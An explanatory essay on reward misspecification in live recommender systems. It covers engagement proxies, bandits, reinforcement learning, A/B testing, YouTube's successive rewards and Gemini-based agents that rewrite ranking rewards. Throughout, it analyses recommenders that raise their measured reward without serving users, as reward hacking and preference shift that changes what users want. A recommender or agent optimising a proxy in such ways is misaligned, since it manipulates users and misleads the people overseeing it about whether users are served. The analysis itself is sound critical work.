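# Reward misspecification in live recommender systems that learn from user behaviour

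## How a live recommender is given a reward and learns from its users

A recommender system is software that picks the few items each person sees from a stock of videos, posts, songs or products too large for anyone to look through. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s. Social media firms followed only in the 2010s (Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), and recommenders now order the feeds of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X. Most of these systems learn while in use. The firm records how people react to what they see and trains the next version on those reactions to increase some number, such as minutes watched or a weighted count of likes and comments. That number is usually called the reward, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial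 and error.

Firms choose a reward they can count, hoping it tracks something they cannot, such as whether people are glad they opened the app. The reward is misspecified when an increase in it does not reliably mean more of what some named party (the user, the firm, society) wants. Learning from live data can widen the gap between the reward and what that party wants, because each version of the system helps produce the data the firm uses to train the next one.

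### Showing, recording, retraining

When someone opens the app, a fast first stage narrows the catalogue to a few hundred candidates, a slower model scores each one for that user, and the app displays the top of the list. The rule that decides which items a user sees is the recommender policy, usually a trained model with hand-written adjustments. The app then logs engagement signals, which are behaviours such as a click, a swipe after four seconds, or a comment. The firm periodically retrains the model on the new log. This creates a feedback loop, because the policy determines what people can react to and their reactions shape the next policy.

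Firms rely on behavioural data because there is so much of it. Narayanan roughly estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos, far more data than any questionnaire could collect. Firms also get this data for each item. They can't tell from a goal like "users who are still happy with us in three years" which of 300 posts to put first tonight, so they use engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure.

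Platforms have evidence to support using engagement as a proxy. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. The ordinary feeds in such experiments contained many other ingredients, so the whole effect cannot be attributed to engagement prediction. These experiments also did not establish whether the people who come back are better off for it.

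### Three designs

Write r_t for the reward at step t: 1 for a click and 0 for none, say, or the minutes watched. Some systems maximise only the reward of the present step. Others maximise the discounted return, which adds up the rewards of a whole sequence:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ r_t

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0, only the present reward counts. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value at γ = 0.9 and about 0.1% at γ = 0.5.

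The commonest design on social media is a value model, and it involves no return at all. Supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples with known outcomes, produces a prediction for each thing the user might do with an item. The value model multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up:

score = Σ w_k × P(action_k)

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes such a formula in the code that Twitter published. The predictions come from data, but people usually set the weights, and the weights can decide which post ranks higher. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and another has 8% and 4%. If a like is worth 1 and a comment 10, the posts score 0.30 and 0.48, and the second ranks higher. If a comment is worth only 2, the same predictions about users give scores of 0.22 and 0.16,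 and the first ranks higher.

A contextual bandit learns from the results of its own choices. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) built one for Yahoo's front page. At each visit, the algorithm took in a description of the user and the available articles (the context), picked an article, and received a reward of 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. It then updated its estimates. Such an algorithm has to balance exploitation, showing the article that looks best so far, against exploration, showing a less certain one to learn more about it. On a log of over 33 million events, the algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context. However, it treats each visit as a separate trial, so it doesn't account for the possibility that today's article changes what the same reader will click tomorrow.

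Full reinforcement learning can account for a recommendation's later effects. In the formulation in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the user's history is a state, a recommendation is an action, and the action affects the next state. Training looks for the policy with the highest discounted return over the sequence, so an item that brings little immediate reward can be chosen because of what follows it. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies this to listening sessions with a policy-gradient method, which shifts the policy's probabilities towards choices that preceded high returns. In estimates from logged data, that policy beat a supervised model trained only on the choices with good outcomes. The margin measures what planning over the session adds,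 but estimates from logs are weaker evidence than a live test.

In the strict sense, reinforcement learning means learning over sequences, but researchers use the term loosely. Lin and colleagues leave bandits out of their survey because bandits differ from full reinforcement learning, while Li and colleagues note that some of the literature calls the contextual bandit "associative reinforcement learning". A system can also use rewards, even long-term ones, without learning over sequences. *GenRec* (2026), which describes a ranking model at Netflix, uses separate reward models to estimate how strongly a given piece of viewing is associated with long-term satisfaction, then gives high-value examples more weight in ordinary supervised training. The stated reason is that this is easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning.

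### The outer cycle

In all three designs, people also change the system through a slower, outer loop. Engineers propose a change, such as a new weight on comments, and run an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version, another keeps the old one, and the firm compares them. If the relevant metrics improve, the change goes live for everyone and becomes the baseline for the next proposal. The slower business measure that governs these decisions, such as retention, is often called the north star metric.

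Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can maximise something. The highest level is company goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users. The next is team goals, which firms measure over 6 to 12 months against a "holdback" group that never received the new features. The third is the launch metrics of single experiments, which typically run for one or two weeks. The lowest is the predicted actions inside the ranking formula. The claim that a platform maximises watch time could refer to any of these levels, and could be true of only one.

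The outer cycle matters because it is itself a search by trial and error. Engineers running a feed made only of supervised predictions might try fifty sets of weights a year and keep whichever brings people back most often. If weights that favour quarrels bring people back, the engineers will keep them, even if nobody intended quarrels and no model planned ahead. Because whatever raises the launch metric is kept, a flaw in that metric steers the system much as a flaw in a reinforcement-learning reward would. The inner and outer loops are not sharply separate anyway, since contextual bandits, as Narayanan points out, automate part of the work of running A/B tests.

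Short tests are the best-documented weakness of this loop. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to the comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment, removing many of its quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. A month later, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. Two years later, they were less active. In both cases, a firm that looked only at the first weeks would have made the wrong decision, even if it cared only about commercial results.

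Longer tests help detect slow effects on individuals, but they are expensive, and a firm makes so many changes over six months that it can rarely tell which one made someone leave. They also can't detect harms that everyone shares, because an A/B test assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. Narayanan argues that if a feed damages public debate, the damage also reaches the comparison group and people who have never used the app, so the test may show no difference between the groups. Published null results need to be read with this limit in mind. Even large ranking changes have typically moved broad measures such as well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 of a standard deviation, and Cunningham and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that platforms have no such effects.

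Firms also have no independent right answer to check a reward against. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) contrasts recommenders with robots in simulation, where success is obvious and immediate. User satisfaction is hidden, and the evidence about it is noisy, sparse and takes days or weeks to arrive, so engineers check a proposed reward against other proxies and then in live deployment. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a typical case. Pinterest built rewards for deeper sessions and for new uses of the site, and A/B tests of them showed gains in engagement and retention. These gains are good evidence that the rewards do what Pinterest wants, but much weaker evidence about anything else, including user satisfaction.

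Outsiders cannot run these tests. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) sorts 154 articles on the effects of recommenders by method (empirical, simulation, observational, controlled). One controlled method that outsiders can use is the sock-puppet audit, in which researchers create automated accounts, script each to behave like a certain kind of user, and record what the recommender shows it. Comparing two puppets that differ only in their first ten videos can show whether those videos change the later recommendations. The audit cannot show how a person would have responded, because a script that always plays the top suggestion will follow a path that most people might abandon at the second step.

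### Four kinds of error, and the question of whose

Rewards go wrong in four main ways.

The signal may fail to measure value. Narayanan gives the example of an advertisement with a picture of earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that if one viewer in a thousand clicks on this one out of morbid curiosity, the click rate looks like success, even though the reward does not include the disgust of the other 999.

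The horizon may be too short, as in the YouTube and Facebook experiments above. A signal that is sound for the period it covers can still be misleading about the next year.

A feed's reward normally comes from the viewer, so it may leave out other people whom the recommendations affect, such as the person a popular post humiliates, the author who gives up because careful work finds no audience, or the voter who never opens the app.

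Lastly, the reward may rise because the user's preferences have changed, which is called preference shift. If someone comes to want whatever is easiest to supply, engagement goes up even though the recommender is no better at serving the wants they arrived with. Full reinforcement learning encourages this most directly, because the policy's actions influence the user's state, and formal work on simulated users has made this point precise. An outer cycle that keeps whatever raises retention can also select for preference shift.

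All of these can be cases of reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up without producing what it was meant to stand for. Whether they count depends on whose goals the reward was meant to represent, since a reward that sells more advertising may be exactly right for the firm. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies target session length and return visits because these represent attention they can sell, which puts advertisers ahead of users by design.

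Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, give the fullest list of objectives a platform might have. They take independent advice as the baseline and list fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform's recommendations to depart from it. The first group brings in money at once and includes favouring the platform's own products, sponsored placement, and showing items to learn a user's preferences. The second, which includes engagement and retention, builds future value for the platform. The third includes political influence, but also public welfare and the safety of the platform, so a departure from independent advice is not always in the firm's favour, as when a platform demotes a rumour that a user would happily have read.

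Competition does not necessarily align the firm's interest with everyone else's. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Recommendation Power and Competition*, model purchase recommendations for goods whose quality buyers discover only by trying them, and find conditions under which two rival firms both choose biased recommendations. In their model, a firm may deliberately recommend purchases that reduce the combined gain to buyers and sellers. Anyone who calls such a reward misspecified therefore needs to say whose goal it fails to match. The answer also affects the remedy, because a firm has a reason to fix a reward that mismeasures its own goal, but not one that departs from other people's interests in a way the firm profits from.

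### Users with inconsistent preferences

A firm that cared only about its users could still choose the wrong reward. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes such a firm in order to separate bad measurement from bad motives. The paper compares the firm to a party host who kindly refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The refill would have been fine if the bowl had held salad.

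Their model splits the user in two. "System 1" is impulsive: with probability p an item appeals to it, and then the user goes straight on to the next item without deciding anything. "System 2" is the considered self. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each one, and every item costs it W, the value of doing something else. It can end the session only when system 1 is not engaged, but it also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it foresees its own weakness when it does so. For a user who takes part, the expected results are

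utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the stretch that the user enjoys, and the second covers the scrolling afterwards, which lengthens the session but lowers the utility. Suppose W = 1 and v = 2. With q = 0.95 and p = 0, an average session is 20 items long and worth 20 units to the user. With q = 0.9 and p = 10/11, an average session is also 20 items long but worth nothing to the user. A firm that records only session length cannot tell these two users apart.

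The problem gets worse if the firm optimises for engagement. Suppose its choice of content can alter only p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Sessions then lengthen steadily as p rises, and are longest when the user's utility from the app has fallen to zero. If p rises any further, the user quits. The firm's data show a run of successful experiments, and then the user leaves for no apparent reason. Engagement can be a better guide in other cases, but the firm does not know which case it is in. If content becomes more valuable and also holds the considered self's interest for longer, engagement and utility rise together. If value and moreishness rise together, engagement can be a good guide to utility for a while and then a bad one.

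The model is theoretical and includes no measurements of real users. It also leaves out retraining, since its items come from a fixed distribution. It treats system 2's view as the user's real preference, which is a substantive choice because some people would defend an evening of idle scrolling even on reflection. Still, the argument establishes that longer sessions alone are not enough to conclude that users are better served, even when no one is trying to exploit them.

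Platforms can also ask users for their preferences, through surveys or buttons such as "not interested", but the answers have their own problems. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that users often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others, and that on five-point scales it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5. Few users touch the controls (a few per cent at most on most platforms), and some who do are trying to suppress a rival's posts. Answers are so scarce that firms train models to predict the missing ones, but one platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at only about 0.2. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) lists response bias as a further problem, and observes that most existing remedies rely on behavioural proxies, which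 the questionnaire was supposed to correct.

Even accurate survey answers can fail to reflect everyone's interests. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content, but may also have reinforced echo chambers. Surveys still have an advantage over clicks, because a firm can survey a random sample of users and so hear from more than the heaviest ones. Cunningham and colleagues list asking users about individual items more widely among the most promising near-term steps. That seems right, provided firms treat the answers as imperfect evidence.

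### Two videos

In an invented example, people watch video A for 10 minutes on average, and those who later answer a survey give it 2 out of 5. Video B averages 6 minutes and a rating of 4.5. For the last row of the table, suppose also that people who saw A come back the next day for 4 minutes and people who saw B come back for 12.

| Reward | Video A | Video B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 10 | 6 | A |
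| Later rating | 2 | 4.5 | B |
| Minutes + 1 × rating | 12 | 10.5 | A |
| Minutes + 2 × rating | 14 | 15 | B |
| Minutes today + 0.9 × minutes tomorrow | 13.6 | 16.8 | B |

Under the mixed rewards, B wins if a rating point is worth more than 1.6 minutes, but the engineers cannot determine from data whether it is. The last row favours B only because of what it assumes about the next day. If A is habit-forming and the next day brings 12 minutes for A and 4 for B, the totals become 20.8 for A and 9.6 for B. A longer horizon then makes the wrong choice look better, because the signal itself is faulty.

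The system first shows each video 5,000 times, and the firm then retrains it on minutes watched. In the next 10,000 showings, it picks A except for 2% that it fills at random, so A gets 9,900 showings and B gets 100. If one viewer in a hundred answers the survey, the firm collects 99 ratings of A and one of B. Without the random showings, it would collect no ratings of B.

The log holds reactions only to what the policy showed, a problem called exposure bias. Li and colleagues stress the same point about bandits, which receive no feedback on the options they pass over. Small differences between posts can grow much larger this way. Narayanan suggests that a post only 10% more engaging than another might get a hundred times the reach.

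Deliberate exploration is the standard remedy. Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to a slice of its traffic, and *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) uses the data from that slice to evaluate new algorithms fairly. Li and colleagues' own method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each article's estimated payoff, so that rarely shown articles are shown more often. Exploration improves estimates of the reward, but here the problem is the reward itself, so showing B more often would only make the estimate of its six minutes more precise.

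Suppose the firm later decides to reward ratings instead. It must then learn a new policy from a log that the old policy produced, which is called off-policy learning. A common correction gives more weight to logged events that the old policy was less likely to produce. The old policy had a 1% chance of showing B, so evaluating a policy that always shows B means counting each of B's events 100 times, and the estimate of how much people like B depends on one person's answer.

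## YouTube: from watch time to rewards written by language models

YouTube has changed its reward several times, each time to fix a problem with the previous one. It first optimised its recommendations for views. Whether someone clicks on a video depends mostly on its title and thumbnail, so this reward favoured misleading ones. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, the minutes people spend watching, and set a goal of a billion hours a day, which it reached in 2016. A video that people abandon after ten seconds adds little watch time. But watch time also counts the minutes of viewers who aren't glad they watched and just haven't left yet, and a long video can accumulate more of it than a short one that people like better. YouTube later began to refer to "quality watch time" and surveyed viewers about whether particular videos had satisfied them.

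Most of what outsiders know about the later rewards comes from papers by Google engineers. These papers describe the learning methods in detail, including the equations, but the rewards only in outline. The live results come from the engineers' own A/B tests, which nobody outside the company can repeat.

### A policy over millions of videos

One fault of watch time, at least when a system counts it video by video, is that it ignores effects on later viewing. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes YouTube's attempt to fix this with reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The system was one of many candidate generators that nominated videos for the homepage and for the side panel next to a playing video. A separate model then ranked the nominations, so the new policy only partly controlled what people saw.

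The policy starts from the user's history. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one event at a time, condenses that history into a list of numbers, s. Every video a also has a list of numbers, v_a, which the system learns. The policy then gives each video a probability:

π(a|s) = exp(s·v_a / T) / Σ exp(s·v_a′ / T)

The product s·v_a is large when the user's list and the video's list match well. The denominator sums over all of the millions of available videos, so training estimates it from a sample, and the live system looks up only the best matches. The temperature T, normally 1, controls how widely the policy spreads its choices, and a high value makes them nearly random.

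A recommended video that the user does not click earns zero reward. For clicked videos, Chen and colleagues say only that the immediate reward reflects "different user activities", though they give clicks and watch time as examples of the signals they hope to improve. The return R for a recommendation is the sum of the rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours, with later rewards discounted. They describe the aim as long-term satisfaction, but the return covers ten hours at most. If someone stays up too late watching, resents it, and deletes the app a few days later, the return includes neither the resentment nor the deletion.

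REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, connects the return to the policy. For each logged recommendation it changes the model's parameters in the direction

R × ∇ log π(a|s)

which raises the probability of that video, for that kind of user, in proportion to the return that followed. Ignoring the discount, a 3-minute clip that came before another 40 minutes of viewing gets credit for 43 minutes, while a 10-minute video after which the user left gets credit for 10. The algorithm has no way of knowing whether the clip caused the 40 minutes. It relies on averaging over a huge number of sessions. And because a reward of zero produces no change, the policy learns nothing directly from a recommendation that a viewer saw, disliked and skipped. Chen and colleagues defend leaving these out on the ground that users probably don't notice them.

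### Correcting for what earlier policies showed

The update above is sound only if the policy in training also chose the videos in the log. This was not the case at YouTube, where the logs arrived every few hours and other recommenders, some of them very different, had chosen many of the videos. Chen and colleagues analyse the effect of ignoring this mismatch in a simplified setting without user states. Training then converges to a policy that picks each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often it was shown under β, the mixture of policies that produced the log.

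Their simulation has ten videos with rewards from 1 to 10 and a logging policy that favours the worst, showing the video of reward 1 ten times as often as the video of reward 10. Without a correction, the learned policy gives the best and worst videos the same probability, about 4.5%, and gives the two middle videos about 13.6% each. The feedback loop produced this bad policy even though the reward was perfectly specified.

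The remedy is the usual off-policy correction, here an importance weight that multiplies each update:

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

With this weight, the simulated policy learns to pick the best video every time, regardless of which videos the logging policy picked most often. A live service adds three complications.

YouTube had no record of β. The team did not control all of the recommenders, and some always made the same choice in the same situation, so those had no useful probabilities to log. The team therefore trained a second model, on the same summary of the user, to estimate how likely the mixture of recommenders was to choose each video.

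An exact correction would also have to account for everything that follows a recommendation, since a different policy would have led the user into different situations later. That requires multiplying many ratios, and the product varies widely. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current step, which makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, published in 2026, builds on their method and reweights over several steps.

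A single ratio can also be extreme, like the hundredfold weight on video B in the earlier example, and a few lucky reactions can then dominate training. The team capped the weight at e³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to e⁵, about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. However, the cap limits the correction for the videos that earlier policies neglected most.

### Choosing a page of videos

YouTube shows many videos at once, and a policy that has learned to pick the single best one has little to offer for the second place. Suppose the system draws K times from the policy and removes duplicates. A video with probability π then appears on the page with probability

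α = 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ

Training for α rather than π multiplies each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. The live system used K = 16. A good video that the policy picks 1% of the time gets a multiplier of about 13.8, so training raises its probability quickly. At 20%, the video already appears on 97% of pages and the multiplier has dropped to about 0.56. Training then raises its probability much less, and other good videos can gain probability. This top-K correction makes the simplifying assumptions that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's return doesn't depend on its neighbours.

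The team tested the parts one after another, over several days each. To test exploration, they sampled videos from the policy's own probabilities, because showing videos at random would have produced inappropriate recommendations. Adding data from 5% of users who received such samples raised viewing time by 0.07%. The importance weight, tested next, nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos. This is good evidence that it weakened the tendency of popular videos to become more popular because the system kept showing them. Viewing time did not change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos. The top-K correction then reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16% but raised viewing time by 0.85%, which is 8.5 million hours a day on a service with a billion hours of daily viewing.

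These tests are strong evidence that the method increases viewing but weak evidence about satisfaction. This is partly because Chen and colleagues interpret different viewing patterns as improvements. They take the rise in videos viewed after the second change as a sign of more enjoyment, but they also describe the third change as a better experience, even though people then watched slightly fewer videos for longer. They report no survey answers for either change. Both groups in every test also had the same reward, so the results compare ways of maximising it and cannot show whether that reward was a good choice.

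Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, took a different approach to the page, which they call a slate. Learning the long-term value of every possible slate is hopeless: there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 videos from 1,000. Their method, SlateQ, learns a long-term value for each video and combines these with a model of which one the user will choose:

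value of slate = Σ P(user chooses i from the slate) × value of i

The sum includes the option of choosing nothing. The decomposition assumes that what happens later depends only on the video the user picks, not on the ones they passed over.

An invented example shows what this adds. A slate holds three videos that users choose with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and whose long-term values are 20, 40 and 10. With probability 0.4 the user chooses nothing, which has a value of 5. The slate's expected value is 17. If the third video is replaced with one that is six times as eye-catching but no more valuable, the new video takes 40% of the choices, partly from the better videos. The slate's expected value falls to about 14.7, but a system that counted clicks would rank it higher because the share of visits that end in a click rises from 60% to 73%.

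Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ live on YouTube's homepage and report that it produced significantly more engagement than a system that optimized only for immediate responses. The reward was the degree of engagement, so SlateQ, like the REINFORCE recommender, optimized over a longer period without changing what the reward measured.

### Survey answers in the reward

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2021) changed the reward signal itself. They describe the service only as a large commercial platform, both there and in the conference version with the same figures, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). But YouTube's engineers later cited the work for the definition of their own reward, so YouTube was using something close to it.

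The team first examined more than two million cases in which a person had both consumed an item and rated it from 1 to 5. Median completion, the share of an item that a person finished, was higher for items with higher ratings. But completion varied widely within each rating, and people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it quite differently. This is direct evidence, from the kind of data the reward uses, that behaviour leaves out much of what people say about an item.

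Ratings are too scarce to use on their own. About 2% of survey requests got an answer, and only about one in thousands of engagement signals came with a rating. The team therefore trained a second part of the network to predict, for every item a person had consumed, the probability that they would have given it a 4 or a 5. The reward became a product:

reward = engagement × predicted satisfaction

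Simple multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. It worked better to multiply only when the predicted probability was above a threshold of 0.75, and otherwise set the reward to zero. For example, if engagement is measured in minutes, a 10-minute item with a probability of 0.7 scores 7.0 under simple multiplication, and a 6-minute item with a probability of 0.9 scores 5.4. With the threshold, the longer item scores 0 and the shorter one still scores 5.4.

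The design partly fixes the problem with watch time, because long viewing earns no reward if the model predicts that the viewer will be dissatisfied. But it still rewards length among items above the threshold, so one that people watch for an hour scores higher than one that satisfies them in ten minutes.

The quality of the reward depends heavily on the predicted ratings. Most recorded ratings were high, possibly because people answer more often about things they liked, so a model could end up predicting that every user is satisfied with every item. Giving low ratings three or five times the weight in training worked best against this, and the team then rescaled the predictions to match the real proportions. They also found that the summary of a user's history was as good a predictor of ratings as all the item's features together. The model may therefore be partly learning which users tend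 to give high ratings. If so, the threshold could remove most of the reward from users who habitually rate harshly, and the policy would learn less from them than from users who are easily pleased.

In live tests lasting over a month, the new reward increased "satisfied engagement" by 0.23% and reduced unsatisfying engagement by 0.93%, compared with a REINFORCE policy rewarded for engagement alone. These figures need some caution because the measure of success was partly a prediction. A separate model estimated how people would have rated each item, and the team combined its estimates with observed engagement. This model and the one behind the reward had different designs and inputs, but if the people who answer surveys are unusual, both can be wrong in the same direction. The reward may also have come to fit the measure of success. Predicting whether an item would satisfy users worked better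 in live tests than predicting the exact rating, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest this might be because the measuring model was trained with a similar objective.

Other results make it less likely that the gain was only an artefact. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11%, and dismissals, where a user tells the system to remove an item, fell by 3.03%. The satisfaction model in the reward had not used any of these three signals. The agreement among these measures is the best published evidence that survey-based rewards can make recommendations somewhat more welcome to users. The effects are small, and a month is too short to show whether they made people better off.

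### The Learned Ranking Function

These changes affected how YouTube nominated candidate videos. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to the final ranking, first on the watch page and then on the homepage and in Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos. YouTube had previously combined its predictions of user behaviour in a formula that engineers designed and a search program tuned, much like the value models on other platforms. The Learned Ranking Function takes these predictions as input and learns to order the videos for the highest return. This is reinforcement learning in the strict sense, though the model is small by current standards, with around ten thousand parameters. Each version trains on a small slice of traffic that it serves itself, so training doesn't require importance weights.

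The main reward is user satisfaction on watches, which Wu and colleagues define similarly to Christakopoulou and colleagues. It counts what happens across YouTube after a user sees a page, even if they click on nothing there, because a user who ignores the suggestions beside a video may find something on the homepage. A video therefore gets credit only for its lift, the difference in expected future reward between the user clicking on it and abandoning the page.

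The ranking also needs to know how people read a list. The model supposes that a user goes down it and, at each video, clicks, leaves or moves on to the next. Wu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the best order comes from scoring each video separately:

score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × (value if clicked − value if abandoned)

Suppose that abandoning the page is worth 24. Video X has an 8% chance of a click and a 2% chance of making the user leave, and is worth 30 if clicked. Video Y has chances of 6% and 4% and is worth 34 if clicked. X scores 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and Y scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Y comes first. If abandoning the page were worth 0, X would score 24 and Y would score 20.4, so X would come first.

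Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on real users. When they set the value of abandonment to zero, the reward from the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, while the platform's top-line metric fell by 0.46%. This is an unusually clean measurement of a misspecified reward. The page raised its own reward partly by keeping viewing that would have been worth more elsewhere on YouTube. Engineers noticed the loss only because they also measured the platform-wide total, and they would not have seen a similar loss outside YouTube, such as lost sleep or neglected homework.

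The system also keeps several secondary objectives above set levels while maximising the main reward, and it adjusts their weights automatically during training. With this method, a change to the model's architecture that had previously shifted one secondary objective by 13.15% shifted it by 1.46%. Wu and colleagues do not name the secondary objectives, so readers cannot tell what YouTube will not sacrifice for the main reward.

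The first version of the Learned Ranking Function beat the hand-designed formula by 0.21% on the main metric, and the model of how people read a list added 0.66%. These tests show that the system produces more predicted satisfied viewing, but they add no new evidence that this quantity is the right one, since the reward and the metric share the same definition. The system also learns from records of the past few days, so the term "long-term" needs qualification.

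### Agents that propose the reward

Until then, people had written the rewards. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* describes how YouTube handed much of that work to agents built on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. These agents are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools, such as a database query or a training run. Most of the work used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

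The engineers divide the problem into two levels. At the lower level, ordinary training finds the parameters θ of the ranking model that best fit a chosen reward. At the upper level, the agents look for the configuration Φ that performs best once it is live:

lower level: θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises the training loss under Φ

upper level: Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), within limits on cost

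Φ includes the reward definition, the model architecture and the training algorithm. M stands for the north star metrics. The lower level is reinforcement learning, since the production model estimates the long-term value of a ranking. The upper level is the outer cycle of proposals and A/B tests, where language models do most of the engineers' work.

A fast agent, which wakes every five minutes, generates candidates. For rewards, it first queries user logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also get more watch time. It then edits the code that computes the reward, trains a model on the result, and checks whether the model's scores agree with some other user behaviour. One such check, "long-watch correlation", is high if the model gives high scores to videos that people go on to watch for longer than a set time. Comparing training losses would not show which reward is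 better, because a reward that counts only clicks is easier to predict, and so has a lower loss, than one that also counts satisfaction.

Once a day, a slow agent ranks the candidates using the fast agent's scores and any live results so far, then sends the best to A/B tests. It also collects the tests' metrics and stops those that no longer look promising. Both agents read a shared journal of past attempts, so later proposals should be less likely to repeat the idea behind a reward that looked good in the logs but failed with users.

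The published example of an evolved reward begins with this formula:

(factorA + factorB) × exprC

The agent added a multiplier:

factor_new × (factorA + factorB) × exprC

The new factor has the form max(…, 1 − max(0, x)/…), where the dots stand for parts the engineers withheld. They say the factor indicates whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. If the hidden divisor is positive, the reward shrinks as x grows, until it reaches a floor. A missing x counts as zero, so it doesn't reduce the reward. The factor may be meant to discount videos that keep playing after a viewer has stopped paying attention, which would fix a real fault in watch time, but the published form isn't enough to confirm this.

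The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals, of four of the agents' changes on the main YouTube surface (the page or feed under test).

| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New reward formula | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| New model architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
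| Refined architecture | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |

Gains of this size are normal on a mature system. Over six months, the agents' average improvement was larger than that of 64% of manual launches on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface-level metric. The agent took two weeks to find four values for the retuned settings that improved both metrics, after engineers had tried for several months and failed. The language models cost about $20,000 over half a year.

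People still provide the initial research idea and review the live metrics at the end. The agents' instructions also list the online metrics in order of importance and include limits, such as a maximum increase in one of them. So the agent rewrote a proxy for the company's definition of success, although the engineers credit the agent with an ability to "redefine the business logic of success".

### What the gains leave unknown

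*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* warns that a model can get better at a poorly defined reward while users become less satisfied. As a safeguard, a reward must pass a test on live metrics at the upper level before launch. This would catch a reward that looked good in the logs and drove people away, but the test can only be as good as M, which the paper never identifies. The paper introduces the ultimate goal as long-term user satisfaction and then measures progress by "north star business metrics". If the YouTube-level metric resembles the satisfied viewing of the 2024 system, a gain of 0.05% means that people probably watched slightly more of what they would rate highly. If it is the number of daily users or total hours, the same gain is almost no evidence that people were more satisfied.

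In the table, the refined architecture raised the surface-level metric with no detectable gain for YouTube as a whole, and the percentage gain from the agents' new reward was more than three times as large on the surface as across the platform. Some dilution is expected because the surface accounts for only part of YouTube. Some of the surface's gain could also be viewing that moved there from other pages, as in the 2024 test that ignored the value of abandonment. The percentages alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

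The fast agent's filter may also favour a form of watch time, the measure whose faults prompted the search for new rewards. The stated objective for reward proposals is to find signals that strongly predict engagement, and the example of a check is agreement with long watches. A reward that correctly gave lower scores to long viewing that people regret would agree less well with long watches, so it might never reach a live test. The filter need not always work this way, because the hundred or so signals available to the agents include survey responses, and the engineers mention retention and repeat viewing as other possible checks.

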